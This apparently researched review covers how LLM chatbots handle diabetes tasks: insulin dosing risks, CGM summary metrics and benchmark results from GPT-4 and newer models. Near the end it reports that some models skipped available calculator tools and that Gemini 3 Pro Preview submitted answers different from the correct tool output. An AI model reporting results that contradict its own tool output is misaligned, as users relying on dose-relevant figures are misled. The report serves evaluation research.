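# Language-model assistants in diabetes care: errors in calculation and in reading glucose data

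## Glucose monitoring, insulin and what people ask chatbots to do

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which are systems that are trained on text and generate answers to prompts. People with diabetes have begun to use these chatbots for daily tasks such as reading glucose data, counting the carbohydrate in a meal and deciding how much insulin to take. Much of this work is arithmetic on a patient's own numbers, and some of the results determine how much insulin the patient injects.

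### Diabetes and insulin

Insulin is a hormone made in the pancreas. It lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood and limits how much glucose the liver releases. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so patients have to take it for life. The disease often starts early, and Makri (2025) counts it among the most common chronic diseases of childhood. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds weakly to insulin and tends to make less of it over the years. Treatment ranges from diet and exercise to tablets, insulin and other injected drugs. Gestational diabetes appears during pregnancy, when some women need insulin to treat it, and usually goes away after the birth.

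Type 1 diabetes is much less common than type 2. AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports that about 2.1 million Americans have type 1, or 5 to 10% of Americans with diabetes. Most people who ask a chatbot about diabetes probably have type 2, and many of them take no insulin. The riskiest calculations mainly concern people who take insulin.

People who inject insulin several times a day usually take two kinds. Basal insulin is background insulin, which works slowly and covers the body's needs between meals and overnight. A bolus is a fast-acting dose for a meal or to correct a high reading. Its size depends on quantities that differ from person to person:

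- The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio (ICR) is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Someone with an ICR of 10 takes 6 units for a meal of 60 grams.
- The insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. With an ISF of 50 mg/dL (2.8 mmol/L), 2 units bring glucose down by about 100.
- Insulin on board (IOB) is insulin from earlier doses that is still lowering glucose. A bolus goes on acting for hours, so a person who corrects a high reading at noon and again at one o'clock may have most of the first dose still to come. Giving a new dose without allowing for it is insulin stacking.

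The ICR and ISF both run in a direction that is easy to get backwards, since a larger number means less insulin.

An automated insulin delivery system links a pump to a glucose sensor and adjusts the insulin dose. According to *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* (Jendle, Adolfsson and colleagues, 2026), current guidelines treat such systems as standard care in type 1 diabetes, but 22% of people with type 1 choose not to use one and 30% of users stop within 6 to 12 months. Many people still work out their own doses. Yao Qin, a computer scientist with type 1 diabetes who builds a carbohydrate-counting tool, told a conference that even she often skips the calculation and makes "a random guess", AJMC reported.

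Taking too much insulin and taking too little carry different risks. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, which is glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) and is more serious below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). The brain runs mostly on glucose, so symptoms range from shaking and sweating to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Doctors call hypoglycaemia severe when the person needs someone else's help to recover. It can develop within hours of a dose and can be fatal. *Severe Hypoglycemia and Impaired Awareness of Hypoglycemia Persist* (2024), a survey of American adults with type 1 diabetes, found that the problem continues even among people who use sensors and automated pumps. Patients with impaired awareness no longer feel the warning signs.

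Too little insulin leads to hyperglycaemia, which glucose reports record from 180 mg/dL (10.0 mmol/L) upwards, with a second level above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L). A few hours of hyperglycaemia usually do no lasting harm, but years of it damage the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. The acute danger is diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Without insulin, the body cannot use its glucose and burns fat instead, which produces the acids. DKA mainly threatens people with type 1, who have no insulin of their own. Jendle and colleagues report that departures from the prescribed insulin contributed to as many as 75% of hospital admissions for DKA.

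The harm from a dosing error depends on its direction. Suppose a person has an ISF of 50 mg/dL per unit and the correct bolus would bring glucose to 120 mg/dL. Two units too few would leave it at about 220, which the person can see and correct later in the day. Two units too many would, on paper, take it to 20. In practice the body counteracts the fall and the person may eat something in time, but neither can be relied on. A chatbot whose dosing errors averaged out to zero would therefore still be dangerous. So would one that always advised too little insulin to avoid lows, because that can lead to DKA in someone with type 1 diabetes.

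### What a glucose sensor records

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates glucose in the fluid between cells under the skin, typically every 5 to 15 minutes. Glucose in this fluid lags behind blood glucose by some minutes, so a CGM and a finger-prick test can disagree when glucose is changing quickly. A sensor that takes a reading every 5 minutes produces 288 readings a day and 4,032 in two weeks. Some sensors take up to 1,440 readings a day, or one every minute (Klonoff, Bergenstal and colleagues, 2025, *CGM Data Analysis 2.0*). People who don't take insulin now use CGMs too, and in 2024 US regulators approved three for sale without a prescription.

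Each glucose reading contains little more than a time and a number. Meals, doses and exercise appear in the record only if the user or another device adds them. High glucose after lunch may result from a missed bolus, a late bolus or a wrong estimate of what the meal contained, and it is often impossible to tell which from the glucose values alone.

Clinicians can't take in 4,032 separate readings, so they use summaries, usually covering 10 to 14 days. The main one is time in range, the share of readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, reported with the shares above and below that range. The table lists the international consensus targets for these shares, as *Enhancement of Ambulatory Glucose Profile for Decision Assistance and Treatment Adjustments* (Satuluri and Ponnusamy, 2024) applies them, with each percentage converted to hours of an average day.

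| Glucose | Usual target | In an average day |
|---|---|---|
| Above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L) | Under 5% | Under 1 h 12 min |
| Above 180 mg/dL (10.0 mmol/L), including the row above | Under 25% | Under 6 h |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L) | Over 70% | Over 16 h 48 min |
| Below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), including the row below | Under 4% | Under 58 min |
| Below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) | Under 1% | Under 15 min |

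The targets have the same asymmetry as the doses. A person can meet them while spending almost six hours a day high, but not while spending an hour a day low. The standard targets suit most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. In pregnancy, clinicians use a lower and narrower range, and for frail or older patients they accept more time high in exchange for less time low. An assistant that applies the standard table without asking about the patient can therefore start from the wrong targets.

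Mean glucose, the glucose management indicator (GMI) and the coefficient of variation (CV) usually appear alongside the ranges. The GMI uses mean glucose to estimate HbA1c, the laboratory measure of average glucose over the previous two to three months. The GMI and the laboratory HbA1c can differ in the same patient because HbA1c also depends on factors a sensor cannot detect, such as how long red blood cells survive. The CV is the standard deviation of glucose divided by the mean, given as a percentage. It measures how much glucose varies, and the usual target is 36% or less.

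Jendle and colleagues cite evidence that missing only two basal insulin doses or four boluses in 14 days is associated with a fall of more than 5% in time in range.

The ambulatory glucose profile (AGP) puts all this on one standard page, in three panels. The top panel gives the summary figures and their targets, and the bottom panel has a small chart for each day. The middle panel, which takes the most practice to read, overlays about 14 days on a single 24-hour chart. A line marks the median for each time of day, a dark band around it covers the middle half of the readings, and a paler band covers nearly all the rest. Horizontal lines mark 70 and 180 mg/dL.

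A sensible reader checks for lows first. If the lower edge of the dark band dips under 70 at 3 a.m., then glucose at that hour was low on about a quarter of the nights, or three or four nights in a fortnight, even if the median was a comfortable 100. The reader then looks for periods when the median is over 180, and after that at the width of the bands. A wide band after dinner means that glucose varies a lot from one evening to the next, and the daily charts below may help to explain why. The median line combines readings from many days, so it may not resemble any single day.

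Summary figures can also hide problems. Satuluri and Ponnusamy use the term "hidden hypoglycaemia" for a patient who meets the targets for mean glucose, variability and time in range but spends too much time low. Klonoff and colleagues point out that missing data from sensor or connection faults can distort the standard figures, and that many clinicians lack the time to go through the daily charts. This lack of time is one reason a patient might show the page to a chatbot.

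### How the data reach a model

Users can give glucose data to an LLM in four ways, and the information the model receives differs a good deal between them.

The simplest way to ask a chatbot about a dose is to type the numbers, as in "I'm at 210 and about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, how much should I take?" The model then has those two figures and whatever else the user thought to mention. If the user took a bolus ninety minutes ago and leaves it out, the model has no information about the insulin still active from that dose (insulin on board). Dose calculators in dedicated apps work from stored settings, and the better ones keep a record of earlier doses. A general chatbot has the settings and dose history only if someone supplies them.

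A screenshot of an AGP or a phone app takes less effort and looks more complete, but it doesn't include the underlying readings. The model can read printed figures, such as time in range, as text, but it has to estimate the values on a curve from the line's position against an axis. Similarly, it has to estimate portions from photographs of food without being able to weigh them.

Most CGM makers let users export their readings as a spreadsheet file, often in CSV format. Uploading this file can give the model every reading, and many current chatbots can also write and run a short program to analyse it, then report the result. Ordinary software has long analysed these files without an LLM. CGM Trace, a website built by Satuluri and Ponnusamy, applies fixed formulas and decision rules to a CSV file, so the same file always gives the same figures.

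The fourth way is a connected account or app, from which the assistant fetches the data without the user having to export anything. This seems the most reliable route, but it depends on how old the data are and whether the connection carries raw readings, daily averages or only laboratory results. Delay is a problem even between medical devices. The app for InPen, an insulin pen with a built-in dose calculator, receives readings from its maker's own sensors in real time but from Dexcom sensors about three hours late, according to Jendle and colleagues. Readings that old are adequate for a monthly review but useless for deciding on a bolus now.

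The route matters so much because of how an LLM produces an answer. Abuzar and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT for diabetes education*, describe these models as trained to recognise the relationships between words and sentences in context. To produce an answer, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next fragment (a word, part of a word or a few digits), picks one and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

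Calculating a mean requires adding up all the readings and dividing by how many there are, whereas a language model generates likely text. A model asked for the mean of 100, 140 and 180 will almost certainly answer 140, because its training text contains many small sums and the most likely continuation is also the correct one. If asked for the mean of 4,032 readings pasted into the conversation, it may reply "156 mg/dL" without having added anything up. The unit is right and the value is believable, so the user cannot tell from the wording whether the model did the calculation. Newer models do better by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps are also generated text and can contain errors, especially in a sum as long as two weeks of readings.

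When the model writes a program and a computer runs it, the addition is exact, but the program may still read the wrong column, ignore a gap in the data, mix up mg/dL and mmol/L (which differ by a factor of 18) or count the night from the wrong hour. A competent person can find such errors by reading the program, which is an advantage over a number given without any working.

### Who asks, and with which products

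No good figure exists for how many people with diabetes use chatbots in their care. *Navigating Diabetes Management in the Digital Era*, a June 2026 review of how people with diabetes look for health information online, found just one study that directly reported their use of generative AI. The nearest figure comes from Verasight's *Where people go for diabetes guidance* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults in May 2026. Of these, 9.6% said they use AI to learn about diabetes and its management, compared with 44% who named healthcare providers and 12% social media. About four in ten named no source, and many of those presumably have no reason to look. Among respondents who named at least one source, about 16% use AI. The survey included adults with and without diabetes, and using AI to learn about the disease is a much broader category than giving it one's glucose data.

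Surveys about health in general give higher figures. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. A June poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% do so at least monthly, which suggests that most people who try it keep using it. The investment firm Rock Health also found 32% in a December 2025 survey of 8,000 adults, double its 2024 figure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. A West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025 found a lower share, one in four. Cost is part of the reason people use chatbots this way. Among recent users in that survey, 27% said that they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% that they could not, according to HealthDay's *One in Four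 Use AI for Health Information* (2026). NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports some of the largest increases among adults aged 45 and over, which matters for diabetes because type 2 becomes more common from middle age.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites OpenAI for the claim that about 40 million US adults use ChatGPT Health each day. That would be roughly one US adult in seven, for a product less than two months old at the time. The Rock Health results imply that at most about one adult in five used any chatbot for health in a given week, so the figure more likely refers to health questions put to ChatGPT as a whole, perhaps worldwide.

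There is little evidence on what people with diabetes ask chatbots, and it tends to cover general questions. APA-OTS's *Welt-Diabetes-Tag rückt in den Fokus* (2026), a press release from the drug maker Novo Nordisk, lists 20 typical questions that researchers condensed from earlier studies and real chatbot conversations. They include which foods are allowed, what an HbA1c value means, how to lower glucose quickly and what to do about hypoglycaemia. None asks for a calculation from the user's own data. The list is weak evidence of how often people make such requests, because researchers condensing to 20 questions would probably have dropped one as specific as the insulin dose for a particular meal. Citing a small interview-based study, the release also reports that people bring more personal problems to chatbots than to search engines, especially about diet and daily life.

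Clinicians expect people's requests to chatbots to involve data. In a 2026 statement, DTN-UK, the British Diabetes Technology Network, says that general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Grok might help make a first estimate of carbohydrate from a food photograph and spot patterns in glucose data. It also warns that these chatbots cannot safely recommend insulin doses.

Chatbot products are moving towards closer links with patients' medical records. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and users in the United States can connect their medical records to it. Microsoft has introduced Copilot Health. Medical records usually hold HbA1c results and prescriptions, but CGM readings tend to stay with the sensor's maker or on the patient's phone. Even someone who has linked a record may therefore find it most practical to share a fortnight of readings as a screenshot or an exported file. *Should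 I use ChatGPT Health to help manage my diabetes?*, from the Australian charity Diabetes WA, recommends the assistant for more modest tasks, such as preparing questions for an appointment or explaining terms and glucose patterns in general.

More specialised tools include Qin's NutriBench, which estimates carbohydrate from a meal described in ordinary words, works through WhatsApp and can link to Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. But most people use whatever chatbot they already have. In the Rock Health survey, 74% of those who asked AI about health used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and only 5% used a chatbot from their healthcare provider, according to HLTH's *Rock Health Survey Highlights Surge in AI Health Use* (2026). Patient organisations have begun to respond to this. In November 2026 the American Diabetes Association co-hosted free ChatGPT workshops for family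 caregivers in five US cities, Newsroom America reported from an OpenAI announcement.

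## Calculating summary figures from glucose readings

Calculating the figures in the top panel of an AGP requires only counting, averaging and a line of algebra, which a spreadsheet can do from an exported file. Each figure has one correct value once people agree on its definition, so this is the easiest of a chatbot's diabetes tasks to grade. Researchers have used it to test GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023 and early 2024.

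### The formulas

The table works through two weeks of CGM readings, with a mean of 168 mg/dL (9.3 mmol/L) and a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL.

| Figure | Calculation | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | Readings from 70 to 180 ÷ all readings × 100 | 64% |
| Time above range | Readings over 180 ÷ all readings × 100 | 35% |
| Time above 250 | Readings over 250 ÷ all readings × 100 | 9% |
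| Time below range | Readings under 70 ÷ all readings × 100 | 1% |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | Standard deviation ÷ mean × 100 | 50 ÷ 168 × 100 = 30% |
| Glucose management indicator (GMI) | 3.31 + 0.02392 × mean in mg/dL | 3.31 + 4.02 = 7.3% |
| Estimated A1C (older formula) | (mean in mg/dL + 46.7) ÷ 28.7 | 214.7 ÷ 28.7 = 7.5% |

As in the table of targets, the 9% over 250 is already part of the 35%.

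Counting readings measures the time spent in a glucose range only if the readings come at equal intervals. If a patient wears a sensor that records every 15 minutes for one week and one that records every minute the next, the second week produces fifteen times as many readings, so a plain count would reflect that week almost entirely.

Gaps in the data are probably a more common problem. Suppose a sensor should have delivered 4,032 readings but lost 400 of them while glucose was high. If 2,580 of the remaining 3,632 readings are in range, time in range comes out at 71%, which meets the usual target of over 70%. Counting the lost readings as high would give 64%. The 71% is calculated correctly, but only someone who knows about the gap can tell that it is too high.

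Whether a standard deviation meets the CV target of 36% depends on the mean. A standard deviation of 50 mg/dL gives a CV of 30% when the mean is 168 mg/dL, but 42% when the mean is 120 mg/dL.

The last two rows both estimate HbA1c, which Americans call A1C. CGM reports used to print an "estimated A1C". The name changed to GMI in 2018 to avoid confusion with the laboratory result, according to *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*, and a revised formula came with it. *Managing discordance between HbA1c and glucose management indicator* traces the older formula to a 2006–2007 study that produced an equation for estimating mean glucose from HbA1c. Estimated A1C is found by solving that equation for HbA1c. A line fitted to predict one variable from another tends to be too steep when inverted, which is probably part of why the two formulas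 disagree.

The GMI and estimated A1C equations both give 7.0% at a mean glucose of about 154 mg/dL. At a mean of 250, the GMI is 9.3% and the estimated A1C is 10.3%. At a mean of 108, the GMI is 5.9% and the estimated A1C is 5.4%. Someone with a steady mean of 250 who compared an old estimated A1C with a new GMI would seem to have improved by one percentage point. *Managing discordance* adds that it is often unclear which equation a CGM device uses.

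Neither formula replaces the blood test. In 147 people with type 1 diabetes, *The Usefulness of the Glucose Management Indicator* found that the median GMI was 0.1 percentage points too high. The GMI tended to be too low in people with a high HbA1c and too high in people with a low one.

### Two tests of GPT-4

Healey, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A case study on using a large language model*, gave GPT-4 ten simulated glucose records, each covering 14 days for an adult with type 1 diabetes. The records came from a patient simulator that US regulators accept for early testing of insulin-dosing algorithms, and they ranged from good control (a GMI of 6.0%) to poor (9.0%). The researchers uploaded each record to ChatGPT as a CSV file and turned on its data-analysis tool, which let the model write and run programs. The tests date from April 2024 or earlier, since an early version of the paper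 was out by then.

The researchers prompted GPT-4 for ten metrics: the number of days the sensor was active, the share of data it captured, mean glucose, GMI, CV, and the time above 250, above 180, from 70 to 180, below 70 and below 54. They calculated the correct values with their own program. GPT-4 got nine of the ten metrics right in every record. It got time above 180 wrong in four records, each time because it left out the readings above 250.

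Healey and colleagues said the likely cause was a label in their own prompt, which asked for time "> 180" and also called it "level 1" hyperglycaemia. Level 1 meant everything above 180 in earlier guidelines, but it now means 181 to 250, and readings above 250 are level 2. The two instructions therefore conflicted. GPT-4's program calculated time above 180 in six records and time from 181 to 250 in the other four, and its arithmetic was correct in all ten.

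GPT-4 wrote a different program for each record, even though the prompt was identical each time. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, made no difference to the scores. Because the program can vary, a patient who gets a correct answer one month can't be sure that the same request will lead to the same calculation the next month.

The mistake also makes a record look better than it is, because it leaves out the highest readings. In the worked case, it would lower time above range from 35% to 26%, just above the usual limit of 25%. A patient with 30% of readings above 180 mg/dL, including 9% above 250 mg/dL, would appear to meet the target, at 21%.

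Some records had gaps during long periods of high glucose. GPT-4 also did not infer that glucose had probably stayed high during these gaps, whereas a clinician looking at the chart would.

In *LLM-CGM*, two of the same researchers (Healey and Kohane, 2024) then tested GPT-4 on 30 questions in more everyday wording, of the kind a patient might ask, such as "What was my mean glucose?" The first 11 are about summary figures. Most of the rest are about times, episodes and comparisons between days, and GPT-4 did much worse on these. The version tested was gpt-4-0125-preview, from January 2024. It answered questions about five simulated two-week records and five shorter real records from people with prediabetes or no diabetes. The worked case above uses the average figures from the simulated records.

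The researchers compared three ways of connecting the model to the data:

- Pasted text: the prompt contained all the readings and their times, and GPT-4 answered directly.
- Code written once: GPT-4 wrote a program in the language Python, a computer ran it, and the answer came from the output. GPT-4 had no chance to correct the program.
- Revisable code: GPT-4 could run a program, look at the result and write more code before answering.

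The pasted text worked so badly that Healey and Kohane did not publish scores for it. Thousands of readings made the prompt very long, and GPT-4 had difficulty producing even rough estimates. When asked for the mean of one record, it replied that a precise calculation wasn't feasible without computational tools. It warned that its answer was a guess and put the mean in the mid to upper 100s, "possibly around the 180 to 220 range", although those two ranges only partly overlap.

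The two set-ups with code did far better. The table shows how many of the ten records each set-up got right. An answer counted as correct if it rounded to the same whole number as the true value, and a missing answer counted as wrong.

| What the question asked for | Code written once | Revisable code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 |
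| Time in range | 9 | 1 |
| Time above 180 | 9 | 10 |
| Time above 250 | 10 | 10 |
| Time below 70 | 9 | 10 |
| Time below 54 | 10 | 10 |
| Glycaemic variability (CV) | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated A1C | 10 | 10 |

That comes to 96 correct answers out of 110 for code written once and 91 for revisable code. All 19 failures with revisable code were on two questions, time in range and variability.

The variability question read "What was my glycemic variability?" The answer key gave the CV, but GPT-4 returned the standard deviation. This is a defensible reading, since the standard deviation does measure variability, but the target is for the CV. In the worked case, the patient would be told "50", compare it with the limit of 36%, and conclude that their glucose was far too unstable, when the CV is a satisfactory 30%. The same confusion can also make unstable glucose look acceptable. With a mean of 90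 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 35 mg/dL, the CV is 39%, which is over the limit, but a patient who compared 35 with 36% would think they were under it. A person with a low average and wide swings is at particular risk of hypoglycaemia.

The time-in-range result is harder to explain. Healey and Kohane attribute many of the errors on simple questions to GPT-4 misreading the task, but they don't say what went wrong here. Being able to revise the code evidently did not help, even though the set-up that allowed revision found the correct times above 180 and below 70 in all ten records and could have subtracted them from the total to get time in range.

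These results support the explanation for the errors in the earlier study. The question about time above 180 used the word "hyperglycemia" without a level, and GPT-4 didn't systematically drop the highest readings. Only the five simulated records can test this, because none of the real records went above 250. GPT-4 got all five right when it could revise its code and four when it wrote the code only once.

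The estimated A1C score is less informative than it seems. The answer key used the older formula, but a GMI would also have been marked correct for most of the simulated patients. In the worked case, the two formulas give 7.33 and 7.48, which both round to 7.

### Checking the figures against each other

A patient can catch several of these mistakes without writing code. Every reading is in, above or below the range, so the three shares must add up to 100%. In the worked case, 64 + 35 + 1 = 100. If a chatbot leaves the readings above 250 out of time above range, it reports 26% instead of 35%, and the total is 91%. The missing 9 points match the share above 250, which shows where the error is. Rounding can push a correct total to 99% or 101%, but a larger gap means at least one share is wrong.

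The same sum would reveal a wrong time in range wherever the chatbot gave a number. But the check needs all three shares (time below, in and above range), so a patient who asks only "What was my time in range?" cannot do it. Asking for all three at once is safer.

Readers can also check that the CV multiplied by the mean equals the standard deviation, and can work out the GMI from the mean with a phone calculator. The GMI check catches mixed-up units as well. Someone who puts 9.3 mmol/L into a formula meant for mg/dL gets a GMI of 3.5%, far below a healthy person's GMI of about 5%.

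A total of 100 shows only that the shares are consistent with each other. Some reports use a narrower range of 70 to 140 mg/dL. If a chatbot used that range and counted everything over 140 as high, the total would still be 100, but time in range would look much lower than it is. The total would also be 100 if a program had read the wrong fortnight or the sensor had lost a day of high readings. The AGP from the sensor maker's software is a better check, as long as it covers the same dates.

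### Newer models and medical calculators

GPT-4 could not do the arithmetic when the glucose readings were pasted in as text. When it used code, the arithmetic was almost always right, and most of its errors came from calculating something other than what the researchers had meant, which running a program does not prevent.

Neither study seems to have been repeated with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest test on CGM data is *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui, Emami and colleagues, 2026), in which the model only chose which ready-made function to run. The best of six models got 94% of values right on artificial questions and 88% on ambiguous real ones. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from medical calculators in general.

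The main test is MedCalc-Bench, first published in 2024, which has 1,100 questions covering 55 calculators, with 20 questions for each. Each question includes a patient note, and the model has to find the right values in it and calculate a result, such as kidney function or a heart-risk score. A numerical result must fall within 5% of the reference answer, while point scores and dates must match exactly. GPT-4 scored 50.9% when the prompt included a worked example. Newer models do not always score higher when they work without tools. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the average score was about 44%.

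Much of this difficulty comes from having to remember formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added each calculator's formula, inputs and units to the prompt. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 52% to 81.5%. On a quarter of the questions, GLM-4.7's score rose from 36% to 85.5%. Detailed instructions for working through the problem added almost nothing. Krohn-Grimberghe then gave GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong, and it solved 140 of them. Assuming it would also have solved every question GLM-4.6V got right, the ceiling is 95 to 97%.

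From these results Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that recalling the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points of the difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right values in the note for 3 to 5. These estimates are rough because GLM-4.6V had access to Python and may have used it even in the baseline test. Some of the recall errors closely resemble the "level 1" problem, because several calculators exist in an old and a new version and a model may correctly apply the one that the question didn't intend. For a patient, "Give my CV, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean" is therefore a better request than "How variable is my glucose?"

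Models that run code now score well on the corrected version of the test. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% when using Python, both higher than the company's previous generation of models.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, reached a similar 86.7% in October by splitting the work between two models. GPT-5.5 looked up each calculator's rules, wrote a program for it and corrected the program using eight solved examples. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, picked the inputs out of each patient note, and the program calculated the answer. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the task but calculated the answers itself, it scored 69.5%.

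To isolate errors of definition in a 2026 model, Zhong and colleagues fed correct inputs into programs that GPT-5.5 had written without looking up the rules or testing the result. Every program ran without crashing, but about a quarter of the answers were wrong, which shows that a program can run smoothly and still contain the wrong rule. The error rate fell to 5% when the rules were looked up and the programs repaired. Some of these failures concern the test's own conventions for rounding and dates and would do no harm in a clinic.

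The full system still got 146 questions wrong. In 80 of them, the small model had taken a wrong value from the note. In the other 66, the inputs were right but the program was wrong. One program had to convert a dose of the steroid hydrocortisone to the equivalent dose of another steroid. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found a match inside the longer word and applied the conversion for the wrong drug. It returned a plausible 4.89 mg instead of the correct 6.03 mg.

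People make such mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. A misspelling of "liver disease" caused one score to omit the condition, without warning, for every patient who had it. Another calculator, for insulin resistance, multiplied in a unit conversion where it should have divided. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) points out that the benchmark's makers derived the original reference answers with help from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also makes those answers less reliable. Small differences between scores on this test therefore mean little, especially across versions.

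Models do not always use a calculator when they have one. When Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a code tool, some improved greatly, some barely changed and some got worse. GPT-5.1 lost 54 questions when given the tools, and in 44% of them it had never called one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview received the correct answer from a tool 13 times but submitted a different one. A patient who uploads a CSV file should therefore check that the chatbot ran a program. Many chatbots can display the code.

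Scores fall sharply when the question doesn't name the calculation, which is how most patients would ask. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 clinical tasks written in deliberately vague language. The models had to decide which calculators applied, fetch the patient's data from a database and work out the results. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first, choosing about two-thirds of the right calculators and getting 34% of the results right. GPT-5 got 27% right and ran Python about once in every 17 tasks. These tasks are much harder than summarising a glucose file, and the models date from 2025, so the percentages don't apply to a question about time in range.

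*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found an effect of vague wording when it tested MedRaC, an earlier system that looks up a formula and then runs code. MedRaC worked when the question named the calculator. When the questions described only a clinical goal, and one calculator required the result of another, it found no valid formula and scored zero.

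## Finding patterns across days and nights

"How many lows did I have last week?" is harder to answer than a question about mean glucose, because it has no single correct answer until someone decides what counts as one low. Whoever counts them must also group readings into episodes, decide how to handle gaps, compare days and notice when the sensor was wrong. A person looking at a chart does much of this by eye, but a program needs a rule for each step. If the user doesn't supply the rules, the language model that writes the program has to choose them.

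### What counts as one low

Here is an hour of readings from one night, in mg/dL:

| 2:00 | 2:05 | 2:10 | 2:15 | 2:20 | 2:25 | 2:30 | 2:35 | 2:40 | 2:45 | 2:50 | 2:55 | 3:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 67 | 65 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 78 | 81 | 69 | 76 |

The simplest definition counts every unbroken run of readings below 70 as a low. It gives three lows, starting at 2:05, 2:20 and 2:55. Under the usual clinical definition, which is stricter, a low begins only when glucose stays below 70 for at least 15 minutes, and ends only when it stays at 70 or above for at least 15 minutes. That gives one low, starting at 2:20. The last low lasted 5 minutes by the first definition and 20 minutes by the second.

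Both ways of counting lows are reasonable. Random error shifts sensor readings by a few mg/dL, so the single 71 at 2:15 probably doesn't mean that the person had recovered, and the single 69 at 2:55 may not be a real low. The danger is in switching between the two methods. GPT-4's programs varied even for identical prompts, so a patient could get a count of one low in March and three in April even if the two months were equally good.

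Gaps in the data make this harder. If the sensor had lost the readings at 2:25 and 2:30, a program that only goes down the list of readings would find 67 followed by 69, count ten minutes below 70 and report no low under the stricter definition. With a longer gap, a program may instead join a high at 10 p.m. to another at 6 a.m. and report a single high that lasted all night.

A comparison between days depends on which readings are included. If someone asks at noon whether today is going better than yesterday, today has no afternoon or evening readings yet. Including days with little data can also change the result. In a worked example from Cui and colleagues, time in range falls by 10 percentage points from one week to the next if the program counts every day, but by 6 points if it counts only days on which the sensor recorded at least 70% of the time. The comparison also depends on what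 "better" means, since a lower mean glucose is not an improvement if it comes from more time below 70 mg/dL.

The sensor can also be wrong. When someone sleeps on it, the pressure can lower the reading while blood glucose stays normal. This is called a compression low, and on a chart it often appears as a sudden drop followed by an equally sudden rise when the person turns over. Hourly averages hide that shape. *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* (2022) recommends that patients confirm a low sensor reading with a finger-prick test before they treat it, but the test can't confirm a low that is found days later in stored data.

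Clinicians mostly want to know which patterns recur. The same guidelines advise readers of an AGP to look for patterns and trends, and then for their causes, instead of focusing on a single value. The AGP helps by showing the readings "as if they occurred in a single day" (HealthPartners, *AGP Report*, 2025). But merging the days also removes information that a patient may need. If glucose is low at 3 a.m. on four nights out of fourteen, the 24-hour chart looks the same whether those nights were scattered or all followed football practice.

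### GPT-4 on times, episodes and gaps

The later questions in Healey and Kohane's test required many of these choices, but the prompts specified almost none of them. The model was again GPT-4 from January 2024, with the same two code set-ups. The table shows how many of the ten records each set-up got right.

| What the question asked for | Code written once | Revisable code |
|---|---|---|
| When glucose was highest | 10 | 10 |
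| Day most out of range | 10 | 1 |
| When glucose was lowest | 8 | 10 |
| When the latest low occurred | 7 | 9 |
| Length of the latest low | 5 | 2 |
| Length of the longest high | 4 | 2 |
| Number of lows | 3 | 3 |
| Mean overnight glucose | 8 | 5 |
| Meal with the highest glucose | 3 | 4 |
| Whether there were night-time lows | 10 | 7 |
| Highest reading at dinner | 6 | 0 |
| Whether any data were missing | 4 | 4 |
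| Number of sensor disconnections | 5 | 1 |
| Whether today was better than yesterday | 0 | 2 |
| Whether today's maximum was lower than yesterday's | 5 | 2 |

Across these tasks, GPT-4 was right in 59% of cases when it wrote its code once and 41% when it could revise the code, compared with 87% and 83% on the summary figures. It did well when it had to find one reading, such as the highest, but badly when it had to group readings into episodes and then measure or count the episodes. On the longest period of high glucose, it was right in 40% of cases with code written once and 20% with revisable code. On the number of periods of low glucose, it was right in 30% of cases with either.

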